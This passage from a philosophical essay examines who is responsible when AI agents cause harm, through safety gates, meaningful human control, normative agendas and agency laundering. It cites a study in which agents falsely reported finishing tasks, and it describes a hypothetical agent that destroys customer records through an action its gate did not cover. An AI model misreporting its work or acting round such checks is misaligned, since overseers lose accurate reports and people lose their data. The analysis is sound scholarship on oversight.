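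Making $P$ smaller would reduce the problem, but it would also make the agent less useful. The research leader could require approval for every refusal, but she would then have to read her own mail again. Baum and colleagues point out that reviewing each action in this way defeats the purpose of using an agent. A gate that allowed only one action at each step would restore complete foresight, but writing its rules would amount to writing an ordinary program.

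This is a serious objection to Arkin only if the deployer has to foresee particular actions rather than just kinds of harm. An agent that can read addresses may use the wrong one, and the company could have had it check the customer number as well. If foreseeing kinds of harm is enough, the gate does not need to make the agent predictable. But its author has to think about what could go wrong with the actions it allows, and writing a list of prohibitions does little to prompt that.

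### Rules that omit or misdescribe a case

The responsibility advisor is meant to make clear who is responsible if the robot does wrong because its rules were deficient or because someone misapplied them. Baum and colleagues draw finer distinctions for AI agents. In their scheme, the person in charge of the agent sets out a "normative agenda" before it starts, with rules, values and conditions for referring a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects what happened and revises the agenda. The process can fail at specification, translation, compliance or inspection, and where to look for the responsible person depends on which of these failed.

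The versions of the database accident fit this scheme fairly well. If no rule covered the storage service, the specification was at fault, and we should ask who decided what the gate would do with unlisted services. If a rule forbade the deletion but a bug let it through, we should ask who wrote and tested the code. If earlier logs had shown the agent changing storage periods and nobody looked at them, the inspection failed.

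But knowing where to look does not guarantee finding someone at fault. A rule author may have consulted the right people, tested the rules on past cases and still missed something that nobody else had noticed. Revising the agenda helps prevent later accidents, but it doesn't help the people already harmed. It also means the author is now expected to know about the risk, so a second deletion through the same storage service would be hard to excuse.

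A gate can also fail because it applies its rules to a description of the situation, and that description can be wrong. The prohibition on attacking cultural property protects a cemetery only if the system identifies it as one. Arkin's design assumes that robots will eventually be able to identify targets accurately, with a measure of certainty. If a map leaves out the cemetery, the rule's author, its translator and the officer who authorised the mission may all have done their jobs properly. The responsible person, if there is one, may be whoever made or checked the map, and Arkin's list does not include them.

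For an office agent, the equivalent of the map is often a label. A table called "test_old" may contain the only copy of this year's orders. A rule that allows the agent to empty test tables will then allow it to delete those orders, and the person who named the table three years ago may not have expected anyone to rely on the name.

### When the gate is a learned model

Arkin's reply to Matthias works only if the rules stay explicit. Arkin and colleagues therefore advise against using machine learning, such as neural networks, in any of the ethical components. One component, the "ethical adaptor", may change the rules in response to experience, but only between missions, and the operator must receive an explanation of every change before the next mission.

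A company can follow this advice for a gate built from fixed rules, but usually not for the agent itself, which runs on a neural network. So the claim that people can inspect the machine's "beliefs" holds at most for the gate.

It does not hold even there if the gate is a learned model, such as the classifier in Claude Code. An engineer who finds a bad rule can rewrite it and see exactly what changed. If a classifier treats an old remark by the user as permission to delete something, its makers can retrain it or give it new instructions, but they have to test it to find out whether the correction worked and what else it changed. A deployer who installs such a gate to make up for the agent's unpredictability is relying on a second system that is unpredictable in the same way.

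*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) goes further and denies that systems built by optimisation can have real boundaries. It argues that if enough pressure from reward makes a system give up a boundary, that boundary was only a strong preference. It concludes that such systems cannot bear responsibility, and that using them concentrates responsibility on the people who design, deploy and operate them.

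The warning about boundaries is useful, since "the classifier blocks deletions" is easily mistaken for a guarantee. But the machine's lack of responsibility does not imply that people are responsible. A storm is not responsible for the damage it causes, and that does not mean someone else must be. The paper also needs to show that the designers, deployers or operators had duties and neglected them, as many may well have.

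Learned gates bring back only part of Matthias's problem. A company can measure how often its classifier misses dangerous actions and examine which kinds it misses. These findings do not predict the next error, but a deployer who has seen them can hardly claim it had no reason to keep a backup, or to use a fixed rule for the few actions that would do the most damage.

### Can accepting responsibility create it?

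Arkin's operator accepts responsibility by ticking boxes and typing a name. Reading the mission information can affect whether she is to blame, but signing does not. Once she has read that the area contains a cemetery, she can no longer plead ignorance, so she is closer to meeting the knowledge condition. If she ticked the box without reading, the record is misleading. She may be to blame for her carelessness, but she did not know about the cemetery. Signing also gives her no more control over the robot, except for the chance to refuse the mission before it starts.

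Some philosophers have made stronger claims for accepting responsibility in advance. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, criticise two such proposals. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggest that a high-ranking person could sign a "blank check" and accept blame for whatever the machines do. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard describe a "moral gambit", in which people who know an autonomous weapon may go wrong use it anyway and accept responsibility if it does.

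Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the blank check a form of scapegoating, because it blames whoever holds the highest office when nobody is really responsible. Against the gambit, they argue that knowing something may go wrong does not make a person responsible for it. Someone who goes on holiday knows they might be robbed there, but they are not responsible if it happens.

The holiday example is less convincing than it looks, because the traveller is the victim and the risk is mostly their own. A deployer exposes other people to risk, often for its own benefit. But the objection still holds in the better example of a careful driver who knows that every journey carries a small risk of killing someone. Signing a form before setting off would not make her a worse or more blameworthy driver.

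Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke propose instead that a machine has no right to act freely, because it cannot recognise anyone else's rights. It can act only on a right that its user lends it, and the user takes on responsibility by lending it. This explains well why a company cannot disown its agent. But the proposal may not avoid their own objection, because a user who lends the right carefully and is then unlucky seems no more at fault than the careful driver.

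Kiener (2025), in *Moral responsibility and artificial intelligence*, defends a more limited power to take responsibility. He calls it a "normative power", an ability to change what one owes to others simply by declaring it, as people do when they make a promise. He does not extend it to blame, because whether a commander deserves blame depends on whether she was at fault, not on whether she signed anything. She can take on answerability, with the duties to explain what happened, to apologise and to try to prevent it from happening again. She then owes these things to the victims, rather than being free to choose whether to offer them. Only a person involved in building or using the system can take on these duties, since a stranger's apology would mean little to the victims.

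This version avoids the charge of scapegoating, but it achieves less. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke think the most pressing question is whom we can blame or punish, and Kiener's power does not answer it. That power also depends on someone coming forward. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze addresses this second difficulty by arguing that computing professionals must take responsibility for harm done by the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for it. An employer could likewise make answerability a condition of the job of running an agent, which is much easier to justify than making blame a condition.

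A declaration may not be necessary. In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener discusses a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Kiener argues that the driver is still answerable because he caused a harm that drivers have a duty to guard against. If the driver dismissed the accident as bad luck, he would wrong the parents a second time. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds instead that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the accident does not reflect the driver's.

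Kiener seems right about what the driver should do, whatever we call it. Baum and colleagues apply the same idea to the person who sets an agent's rules. Because she had an opportunity to take precautions, she is answerable when the agent does harm, even if her rules were reasonable. On this view, the person who wrote the database gate's rules is answerable for the lost records without having signed anything.

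A signature can still help the victims. Kiener thinks that when AI does harm there are usually many answerable people, not too few, and the company's customers cannot be expected to track them all down. If an operations manager has signed for the agent, the customers know whom to ask. But if the records disappeared because the rule author left the gate's default at "allow" without thinking about it, the manager's signature does not shift the fault from the rule author to the manager.

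## When does a gate give people meaningful human control?

"Meaningful human control" is the usual term for the kind of control over an agent that would make it fair to hold a person responsible. An operations manager does not gain this control by signing for the agent. The best-known account of meaningful human control sets two conditions, and a gate can meet one without the other.

The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The British campaign group Article 36 argued that people, rather than computers, should control decisions to use lethal force, and so remain morally responsible for them. Several governments took more interest in this idea than in calls for a ban. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, attribute its appeal partly to its being easy to understand without technical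 knowledge, which gave states a common language. But it was also vague. According to Human Rights Watch, Denmark said that all use of force must remain under meaningful human control, which leaves open how much control that is.

States have not yet agreed to turn the idea into law. In November 2026, the 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Halfway through the conference, 98 states supported one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a notice from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for such a treaty. But the convention works by consensus, and an all-night session broke down on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which relays reporting by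 the Guardian. The conference then asked states to agree, also by consensus, on an instrument that may not be binding. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, also reports that the diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules.

### Tracking and tracing

Philosophers have made more progress on defining meaningful human control. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that being in the loop is not enough to give a person control. Someone whose whole job is to push a button when a light comes on is in the loop, but she has neither the information nor the options to control much.

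Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their account on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of how people control their own actions. On this theory, a person controls an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is the person's own. A man with severe agoraphobia may know that he should go out and help someone in the street but be unable to, because the process behind his behaviour does not respond to that reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are not their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both requirements to include it.

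The first becomes *tracking*. The system must behave differently if the relevant human reasons are different. Suppose an agent proposes a useful action. Let $R$ mean that there is a strong reason against it and $A$ that it goes ahead. In a simple version for gates, tracking requires that

$$R \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} \neg A \quad \text{and} \quad \neg R \mathrel{\Box\!\!\rightarrow} A$$

where $\Box\!\!\rightarrow$ means "if this were so, that would be so". No system manages this in every conceivable situation, so people have to decide how reliable is reliable enough for a given purpose.

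A system can give the right results for a while without tracking anything relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It seemed to work, but it was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A gate that relies on table names has the same defect, because the reason for keeping a table is that somebody needs its records.

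The other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The name comes from cases like drunk driving, where philosophers trace the driver's responsibility for a crash back to the decision to drink.

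The same person must have both halves of this understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody intends any misuse, yet the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

### Two gates for the database

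Suppose the company in the database case has a gate whose only rule is that the agent may never delete a table. The engineer who wrote the rule knows exactly what it blocks, and she knows that the customers would hold her responsible if it went wrong. This gate passes the tracing condition. But it fails the tracking condition, because it blocks the deletion of a table regardless of the reasons for it. In one version of the accident, deleting a small table would have stopped the faulty job and saved the customers' records, but the gate would still have blocked it.

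Suppose the company instead buys a learned gate that estimates whether anyone still needs the records. It lets the agent delete test entries but protects live ones, and it starts protecting a test table if the table comes into real use. It tracks the relevant reasons well in nearly all of the agent's work. However, the engineers who built it know that nobody has tried it on storage services, and they consider that the buyer's concern. The company's operations manager accepts responsibility for the agent but believes the gate covers everything the agent can reach. This gate fails the tracing condition for the same reason the weapon does.

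Both conditions apply to the whole arrangement of people, machines and rules, so the company does not have to fix either problem inside the gate. The strict rule would track reasons better if the agent could wake an engineer authorized to lift it. Changing the surroundings can also help. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could be under meaningful control if it had its own lane. Similarly, the company could have its agent work on a copy of the database.

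Someone may still be responsible when tracing fails. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that there is "arguably a responsibility gap" in the case of the programmers and commanders, but this seems too quick. The programmers could have explained the weapon's limits, and the army could have trained its officers. If they could foresee the kind of harm that might result, they may be to blame for not taking these precautions.

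Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven make part of this argument themselves. They think a pilot has a duty to check before takeoff whether her equipment will let her do what she ought to do in an emergency, and the equipment's designers have a duty to make such checks possible. By this reasoning, the operations manager should have asked what the new gate did not cover, and its makers should have made the answer easy to find. The lack of meaningful control would then be the fault of whoever neglected these duties, so it would not excuse everyone involved.

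### Immediate reasons and long-term ones

A driver may turn right to leave the motorway, to get home, and to be rested for work the next day. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale. *Proximal* reasons are simple and close to the action, such as the intention to brake now. *Distal* reasons are broader and usually further away in time, such as the plan to get home safely. A society's values and norms are even more distal, and often reach the driver through lawmakers and road designers.

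A system can track proximal reasons almost perfectly and still fail to track distal ones. In 2016, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode did not detect a lorry crossing the road, and the crash killed the driver. The company argued that he had not been supervising the car as he was supposed to. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio point out that the car responded to his proximal intentions, since it would have slowed down if he had pressed the brake. But he also had the distal intention of arriving alive, and the car did not detect that he was in no state to take over. If it had, it could have slowed down gradually and stopped in the emergency lane.

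Most gates, too, are better at enforcing proximal reasons than the purposes behind them. "Do not delete this table" concerns a single action, and a rule can enforce it. The rule is meant to keep customers' records safe, but the agent defeated that purpose without breaking the rule in the version of the accident where it shortened a storage period.

Sometimes no single action defeats the purpose. Baum and colleagues' *secretary agent*, which handled the research leader's correspondence, is an example. It shuts students out because they tend to ask for meetings at short notice, when journalists and collaborators have already filled the diary. Suppose 40 people ask for a meeting in one week, and the agent turns down 9 of the 10 students and 3 of the other 30 people. The research leader, who cares a great deal about supervising students, would be appalled.

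A gate that allows each of the twelve refusals separately would allow them whether or not any went to students, so it does not track the research leader's reason. The same problem arises when an unpublished manuscript is forwarded to six people. There may be a good reason to send it to each of them, but she would never have agreed to circulate a confidential draft that widely.

A gate could count refusals, but someone has to decide which ones to count. Nobody can tell from the individual messages that refusals to students matter more than refusals on Tuesdays, and the research leader may not think about it until she sees the figures.

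### The normative agenda

Baum and colleagues want people to do more of their oversight before the agent starts. They compare this to good delegation, in which a manager sets goals and limits, leaves her staff to get on with the work, and looks at the results. They acknowledge a weakness in the comparison. A new employee learns much of what the manager cares about from training and colleagues, and the manager can ask whether the employee has understood. Nobody can rely on an AI agent to learn this way, so the person in charge has to write down much more of what she wants.

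What she writes is the normative agenda, which they expect to contain four kinds of content. The examples here are invented.

| Content | Secretary agent | Database agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes: what the agent should achieve, and what comes first | Answer routine mail and protect time for research | Remove old test entries |
| Boundaries: what the agent may and may not do | It may decline meetings but not share drafts | It may read records but not delete tables |
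| Considerations: what to weigh when the rules do not settle a case | Students depend on her supervision | Customers cannot replace lost records |
| Escalation triggers: when to refer a matter to a person | A second refusal to the same student | Any service that the agenda does not mention |

A gate can enforce the boundaries and the triggers. It is less suited to the purposes and considerations, which have to influence how the agent chooses among the actions the gate allows. Baum and colleagues therefore see containment, which includes gates, as only part of implementing an agenda. The agent's training must also make it responsive to the reasons in the agenda.

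The person in charge already has many of these reasons because of her roles. As a supervisor she owes her students time, and as a member of an institution she has to keep certain work confidential. But her roles can conflict, such as when a student needs urgent help on the day a funder expects a report. The agenda should give the agent some idea of what to do in these cases.

She will not think of everything, even if she first tries out a draft on simulated correspondence, so the agenda goes through repeated cycles of specifying, running and inspecting. Inspection can reveal a commitment she had never written down, such as giving students priority, or show her where the agent had to choose between considerations she had not ranked. It also gives the people affected a chance to object.

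The unranked choices may be a lasting problem. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) argues that cases where reasons leave a choice open are a challenge for both tracking and tracing. If the reasons for helping the student and for finishing the funder's report do not settle which should come first, the agent has no single correct response to track. The research leader can still decide, and her decision then gives the agent something to respond to.

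The cycle suits the secretary agent better than the database agent. If the research leader notices the pattern after a week, she can apologise to nine students and offer them new appointments. But anyone who inspected the database the morning after the clean-up job would find the records already gone. When an agent can do irreversible damage in a single step, the boundaries and triggers have to be good enough from the start.

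### What the agenda demands of the software

Baum and colleagues also make three demands of the technology that puts an agenda into effect.

A gate must be able to express a person's agenda as reasons, not just as a list of rules. For example, a research leader may normally decline requests from journalists she does not know. If a long-standing collaborator writes to her as a journalist, a rule against unsolicited media requests would turn him away. An agent that had the reason for the rule, which is to save her time for people and projects she cares about, might put him through.

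The agent's behaviour must also be *inspectable*, meaning that she can compare it with the agenda and detect patterns across many actions. A million separate justifications would not help her, because no one could read them all.

Finally, the agenda must be *modifiable*. When she changes one consideration, the change should take effect in the agent without full retraining and before the next inspection. Otherwise she would judge her new agenda by what the agent did under the old one.

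Fixed rules are easier to inspect and modify than learned gates, but they express reasons poorly because whoever writes them has to list every exception. People can give learned gates reasons in ordinary language. Combining the two may give a deployer some of the advantages of both, but someone then has to understand how they interact.

Baum and colleagues suspect that current systems do not fully meet these demands. They cite tests of live agents by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who found eleven kinds of failure, including agents reporting that they had finished tasks when they had not. That failure is especially bad for inspection, because the research leader would be reading a false account of the week. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk agents cannot meet the demands, companies should postpone using them rather than relax the standard.

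This conclusion is strict, and many deployers would reply that an imperfect agenda is better than none. That may be true for an agent that arranges meetings, but it is less persuasive for one that can destroy the only copy of other people's records, because the people who bear the risk did not choose it. The cycle also takes time and attention, and Baum and colleagues admit that it will fail in practice if the person in charge gets no help with it.

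### Whose reasons does the system track?

In *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, Veluwenkamp (2022) finds that the tracking condition is ambiguous between two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is one that somebody acts on, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes that it will rain has a motivating reason but no normative one. Veluwenkamp argues that the theory needs normative reasons. People with an irresistible addiction act on motivating reasons, but they lack control because they cannot act on the good reasons they have to stop.

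This is a problem because on many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, normative reasons are the same for everyone. If the customers' need for their records is a reason to protect the records, it is a reason for the rule author, the engineer, the manager and the firm that built the gate. A gate that responds to this reason does not track the reasons of any one of them. So we cannot use tracking to determine which of them is responsible if the records disappear, although some defenders of the theory expect that we can.

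Baum and colleagues reply that the reasons in an agenda belong to a person because they come from her roles. Confidentiality is in this agenda because the research leader is a member of this institution, so the agent tracks *her* reasons, even if everyone has some reason to want unpublished work to stay confidential.

The reply works for the secretary agent, which has one person in charge. Baum and colleagues leave aside cases where several people share the oversight or an organisation is in charge. The database agent belongs to a company where several people's roles require them to protect the same records, so their roles do not single out any one of them.

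Veluwenkamp offers three responses to this problem. Defenders of the theory could deny that normative reasons are the same for everyone, which would conflict with many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, but would then need a new justification for the theory. Or they could use the tracing condition, rather than the tracking condition, to identify who is responsible. He thinks the last option is the most plausible.

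It also handles a case from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, in which a commander knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They say the weapon satisfies the tracking condition because it responds to her reasons, even though those reasons are bad. If tracking concerns only good reasons, the weapon fails the condition. Either way, she is clearly responsible, because she understands what the weapon will do and knows that others will condemn her for it.

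If Veluwenkamp is right, better rules can make an agent safer without settling who is responsible for it. The company would also have to make sure at least one person knows what its gate does and does not cover and accepts that the customers may hold that person to account.

### Paperwork instead of control

An agenda, a schedule of inspections and a record of revisions can give the impression of control even if nobody reads them. Baum and colleagues raise this objection to their own proposal, worrying about "oversight theatre", in which a company satisfies the regulator's checklist and the agent does what it would have done anyway. The same objection applies to gates, because a log with ten thousand entries marked ALLOW shows that the gate was running, but not that anyone had thought about what it should allow.

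They reply that a document that sets out reasons is recognisably different from one written only to satisfy a checklist, and that looking for patterns in the agent's behaviour is different from filing records of it. They add that the research leader still has to answer for any harm, whether or not she treated the process as a formality. They concede that none of this prevents the illusion of control, and claim only that it makes the illusion easier to identify.

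That is a fair claim, but someone has to look for problems. The students whom the agent turned away are the most likely to notice one, and they cannot read its logs. Baum and colleagues accept that people in this position need a recognised right to challenge what the agent did and the resources to use it, which better software will not provide.

A more direct check, based on the idea of tracking, is to change a reason and see whether the agent's behaviour changes with it. The research leader could add to the agenda that students come first, then send the agent a few trial requests from invented students. The company could mark a test table as live in a copy of the database and have the agent try to empty it. If the results do not change, the agenda or the gate is not giving anyone control over that decision, however thorough the records are.

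## Does having installed a gate excuse those who deployed the agent?

The company in the database case had a gate that forbade its agent to delete tables, but the customers' records disappeared anyway. The managers will probably cite the gate first in their defense, because they took more care than a company that runs its agent without one. But the customers can also use the gate against them. The company must have forbidden deletions because it knew they could do harm, so it has less excuse for ignoring the danger than if it hadn't known.

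Both inferences are reasonable and compatible. On the standard defended earlier, people are to blame if they could have foreseen the kind of harm and failed to take a reasonable precaution against it. The rule is good evidence that the company foresaw the loss of records. It is also evidence that the company took a precaution, though not necessarily a sufficient one.

### Evidence of care and evidence of foresight

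A gate counts in a deployer's favour only for the kind of harm its rules address. A rule against deleting tables is no defence if the agent sends medicine to the wrong address. The deployer also needs some reason to think the gate works, such as having let the agent try to delete a table in a copy of the database and seen the gate block it. A company that bought the gate to satisfy an insurer and never tested it has little reason to think it works.

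The deployer's responsibility also depends on how it uses the agent after installing the gate. Suppose that an agent without a gate would destroy live records in one task out of 1,000, so the company gives it only ten tasks a week. The company then installs a gate that stops nine out of ten of these accidents, and raises the load to 500 tasks a week. Even though the gate works as advertised, the expected number of accidents rises fivefold, from 0.01 a week to 0.05, or from about one every two years to one every five months. The extra work may be valuable enough to justify the added risk, but the gate alone does not justify it.

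A rule also doesn't always show that the deployer foresaw the failure, because it shows what its author foresaw, and the author may not work for the deployer. If the gate maker supplied the rule against deletion and nobody at the company read it, the company may not have thought about deletion. That is a weak defence, because the company could have read the list of rules. Rubel, Castro and Pham make the same point in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* about a company whose software people misused. They consider what the company could have found out under reasonable conditions as well as what it knew.

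This also avoids giving companies an incentive to write no rules, which they would have if their rules counted against them. Suppose three companies lose the same records. The first has no gate and never asked what its agent might delete. The second forbids the agent to delete tables but overlooks the storage service. The third forbids the deletion of tables but turns the rule off to save time. The second is the least to blame, because it tried to prevent the harm and missed a case. Ignorance doesn't excuse the first, since it should have asked what its agent might delete.

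The third company is probably the worst. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) treats a similar case as obvious: manufacturers are to blame if they deliberately remove a critical safety mechanism to improve performance, knowing that this makes harm more likely.

### Is it a fault to have no gate?

Leaving out a safety mechanism is not always as bad as removing one, because the person who removes it must know it was there. But the difference is small if the deployer knew a suitable gate was available and chose not to install it.

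The underlying duty is to guard against harm, and a gate is one way to do that. Kiener thinks everyone who develops or uses AI has a general duty of this kind, and that each role adds more specific ones. Engineers must build in fail-safes, safety consultants must consider rare situations as well as typical ones, and users must keep within the prescribed limits. None of these duties requires a gate in every case. A company whose agent works only on a disposable copy of the database may not need one.

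The case for requiring a gate is strongest when the harm is serious and irreversible, the dangerous action is easy to recognise in advance, and a rule against it has few drawbacks. Deleting a table of customer records meets all three conditions. The case is weaker for the secretary agent, whose refusals were each defensible. A gate can also do harm by causing delay. If an agent dispatches ambulances, making it wait for approval might cause more deaths than it prevents.

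Sometimes no available gate would reduce the risk enough. Baum and colleagues regard the decision whether to deploy an agent as part of the duty to oversee it. On this view, the lack of a suitable gate does not excuse an accident, because the deployer could have kept the agent out of the database.

### Acting through a proxy

A deployer might instead argue that its precautions are irrelevant, because the agent made the decision and nobody controlled it at the time. Porter replies that giving up control is part of delegating. When her boss asks her to arrange a meeting, the boss no longer controls which room she picks. Similarly, someone who hands a task to an autonomous system deliberately gives up control over how the system carries it out.

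Porter's argument rests on three features of delegation. The principal (the person who delegates) starts the task, the proxy takes the principal's place in carrying it out, and the principal authorises the proxy to do so. Starting something isn't enough to make a person responsible for its results. For example, a person who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious. But if a proxy acts in the principal's place and with the principal's authority, Porter thinks the results are attributable to the principal as if the principal had acted personally, even if nobody foresaw them.

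Porter's principals include the user, the regulators who approve a system, and the engineers who "bind" it by setting the limits within which it acts. Writing a gate's rules seems to be binding in this sense. If so, a gate adds the rule author to the principals. It cannot cut the connection between the deployer and the harm, because it is one of the terms on which the deployer delegated.

For Porter, attributability means only that a principal is open to moral appraisal. Whether the principal is also to blame depends on three tests:

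- The principal was not negligent.
- The assessment of the risk took account of moral values, such as whether the people exposed to it benefit and whether they could refuse.
- The purpose was good enough to justify the risk.

A principal who fails any of these tests is to blame, even for harm that no one could have foreseen. In one of Porter's examples, Jacinta rides to the supermarket in her self-driving car. Striped shadows from the trees delay the car's sensors, and it hits a child. Porter holds that, even if Jacinta was not negligent, she is partly to blame for the child's injuries if she took the car only for the fun of using her new purchase. She may not be to blame if she chose it to reduce pollution.

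The third test seems too strict. Careful people drive to the supermarket for convenience, and we don't blame them when a child runs out and they cannot stop. Porter thinks the risk from a machine is different in kind, partly because it may behave in surprising ways that no one can correct in time. But if the car is a safer driver than Jacinta, she exposed the child to less danger by letting it drive. A more moderate version, which requires a better reason for imposing a greater risk on other people, is easier to accept. Tidying up old test entries is a poor reason to give an agent access to the only copy of the customers' records. A good gate would reduce the risk, so a weaker reason would be enough, although the customers would still have had no say.

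Delegating a task to an AI agent also doesn't by itself make the deployer to blame for the agent's failures. If a trusted employee unexpectedly steals from a client, we mostly blame the employee, not the boss. An AI agent cannot take the blame as the employee does, but it doesn't follow that the blame passes to the deployer. A defender of responsibility gaps would say that it falls on no one. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* instead attributes AI's ethical failures to human design choices and arrangements for accountability, even where the technology is opaque. That is true of failures caused by a default nobody checked, but not of every accident. Porter's argument gives the customers good grounds to ask the company about its decision to delegate, but whether they should blame the company depends on its answer.

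### What a deployer can answer

The company, like the engineer whom the customers asked about their records, might offer a justification or an excuse. For instance, it would have an excuse if the gate maker's manual had wrongly listed the storage service as covered. Baum and colleagues add two other replies, exemption and denial.

The company claims an *exemption* when it argues that it had no duty to guard against the harm. Suppose a customer had kept the only copy of his novel in the delivery instructions box. The company had to protect his address, but arguably not his novel. The company could offer a *denial* if, say, a disk had failed an hour before the agent did anything. If none of these replies is available, it can only acknowledge what it did and apologise.

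A gate can support a justification or an excuse, but it is neither by itself. The company still has to explain why this gate, with these rules, was a reasonable precaution for an agent with this much access. The gate's log may also help to establish a denial. Whether the company is exempt depends on its duties, not on the gate.

### Agency laundering

Rubel and colleagues call one way of avoiding such questions *agency laundering*. In their example, the head of a university department wants to abolish phlogiston studies. She has the authority to do it, but she wants to avoid the specialists' anger. So she gives the decision to a committee she knows will vote her way, then tells the specialists that the committee decided.

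By their definition, people launder their agency in some matter when:

1. they are morally responsible for the matter;
2. they ensure that something else, such as a committee or a program, plays a causal role in it;
3. they credit that thing with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability;
4. this obscures how far they themselves caused the result;
5. as a result, they fail to account adequately for what happened.

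Another head of department also appoints a committee whose result she can predict, since hardly anyone in the department likes the subject. But she does it because she believes departments should govern themselves democratically. She isn't laundering anything, because her only relevant action was to set up the committee, and she can give her real reasons for that.

Almost every deployer with a gate meets the first three conditions. It is responsible for what its agent does, the gate affects what the agent does, and most deployers treat their gate as reliable. So the charge of laundering depends mostly on what the deployer says about its own part. A company that says "Our safety layer cleared the action" is laundering responsibility if it leaves out that the gate cleared everything its rules did not mention, and that the company chose this default. It would not be laundering if the company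 said that it allowed unlisted services because constant blocking had stopped work at night, and that it expected its backups to cover the risk. Those may turn out to be bad reasons, but the company would be explaining its own decision.

The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a private company's software to decide which teachers to dismiss. Teachers could not check their scores, and the district would not correct a mistake in one score because it would have had to pay to recalculate everyone's. The district defended the software as a reliable measure of pupils' progress, but that progress is not a measure of how much a particular teacher contributed to it. Rubel and colleagues conclude that the district laundered its agency, meaning that it used the software to obscure its own responsibility.

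Before sentencing Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin judge saw a program's estimate of how likely he was to offend again. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence because the judge had given independent reasons for it. It also barred judges from using such scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. A judge who has to give her own reasons cannot easily use a score to avoid responsibility for the sentence. A deployer could hold itself to a similar rule by justifying the agent's access with reasons beyond the gate's approval.

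The definition is broader than the word "laundering" suggests, because none of its conditions requires an intention to deceive. Rubel and colleagues apply it to Facebook, whose automated system let advertisers target users in antisemitic categories. Facebook said it had never intended or anticipated this. Rubel and colleagues accept that this was "no doubt true" but still count the response as laundering, because Facebook did not explain why it had built a system that ran with so little supervision. On this view, a company can launder its agency while telling the truth, even if it has done nothing else wrong. Failing to explain oneself is a fault, but a much less serious one than appointing a sham committee, so critics should say which of the two they mean.

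Claiming a responsibility gap can also be a form of laundering. Rubel and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer that sells a learning toy without properly testing whether it might knock over a small child. When it does, the manufacturer says nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn. Rubel and colleagues leave open whether real responsibility gaps exist, but this would not be one, because the manufacturer could have tested the toy properly.

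Leibo and colleagues describe a cruder kind of concealment, in which people hide who controls an AI agent behind anonymous shell companies, so victims don't know whom to ask for an explanation. When a company blames its gate, customers know whom to ask, but the company explains the gate's decision instead of its own decision to deploy the agent.

### Answering without fault

Suppose the company was honest and took every reasonable precaution, and the records disappeared anyway. On Kiener's view, the company, like the lorry driver who ran over a child through no fault of his own, still owes an answer for a harm that it helped to cause and had a duty to guard against. He calls this *strict moral answerability* because it does not require fault. The company can avoid blame by showing that it took care, but it has to show this to the customers, which is part of answering.

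Baum and colleagues combine this with the legal philosopher R. A. Duff's principle that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they had a duty to guard against beforehand. So the customers should ask whether the gate's rules and the agent's other instructions protected what the company had a duty to protect, rather than whether anyone at the company foresaw this particular deletion. They should also ask whether the company checked those rules as carefully as the risk required.

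David Shoemaker objects that people are answerable only if they had access to the reasons against what they did, which requires an opportunity to respond to those reasons in the situation itself. Unforeseeable harm leaves no such opportunity. Kiener accepts that answerability requires an opportunity, but he distinguishes the chance to notice and respond to a reason at the moment of acting from the earlier chance to take precautions. Someone who takes a precaution is already responding to the reasons against the harm, because those are the reasons for taking the precaution.

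The rule author was asleep when the agent shortened the storage period at three in the morning, so she could not respond to anything then, but she could when she chose the gate's default on an earlier afternoon.

Shoemaker could reply that this makes her answerable for the default but not for the loss of the records, and that if the default was sensible, there is nothing more to explain. To answer this, Kiener needs a second argument, which he adapts from the philosopher John Gardner. A reason does not disappear when we fail to do what it favours, even if we had a good excuse. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the company's reason to protect the records remains after they are lost. Since it can no longer protect them, it should do the next best thing, which includes telling the customers what happened and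 what it had done to prevent it. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of why it would be wrong to walk away, but does not claim that it is conclusive.

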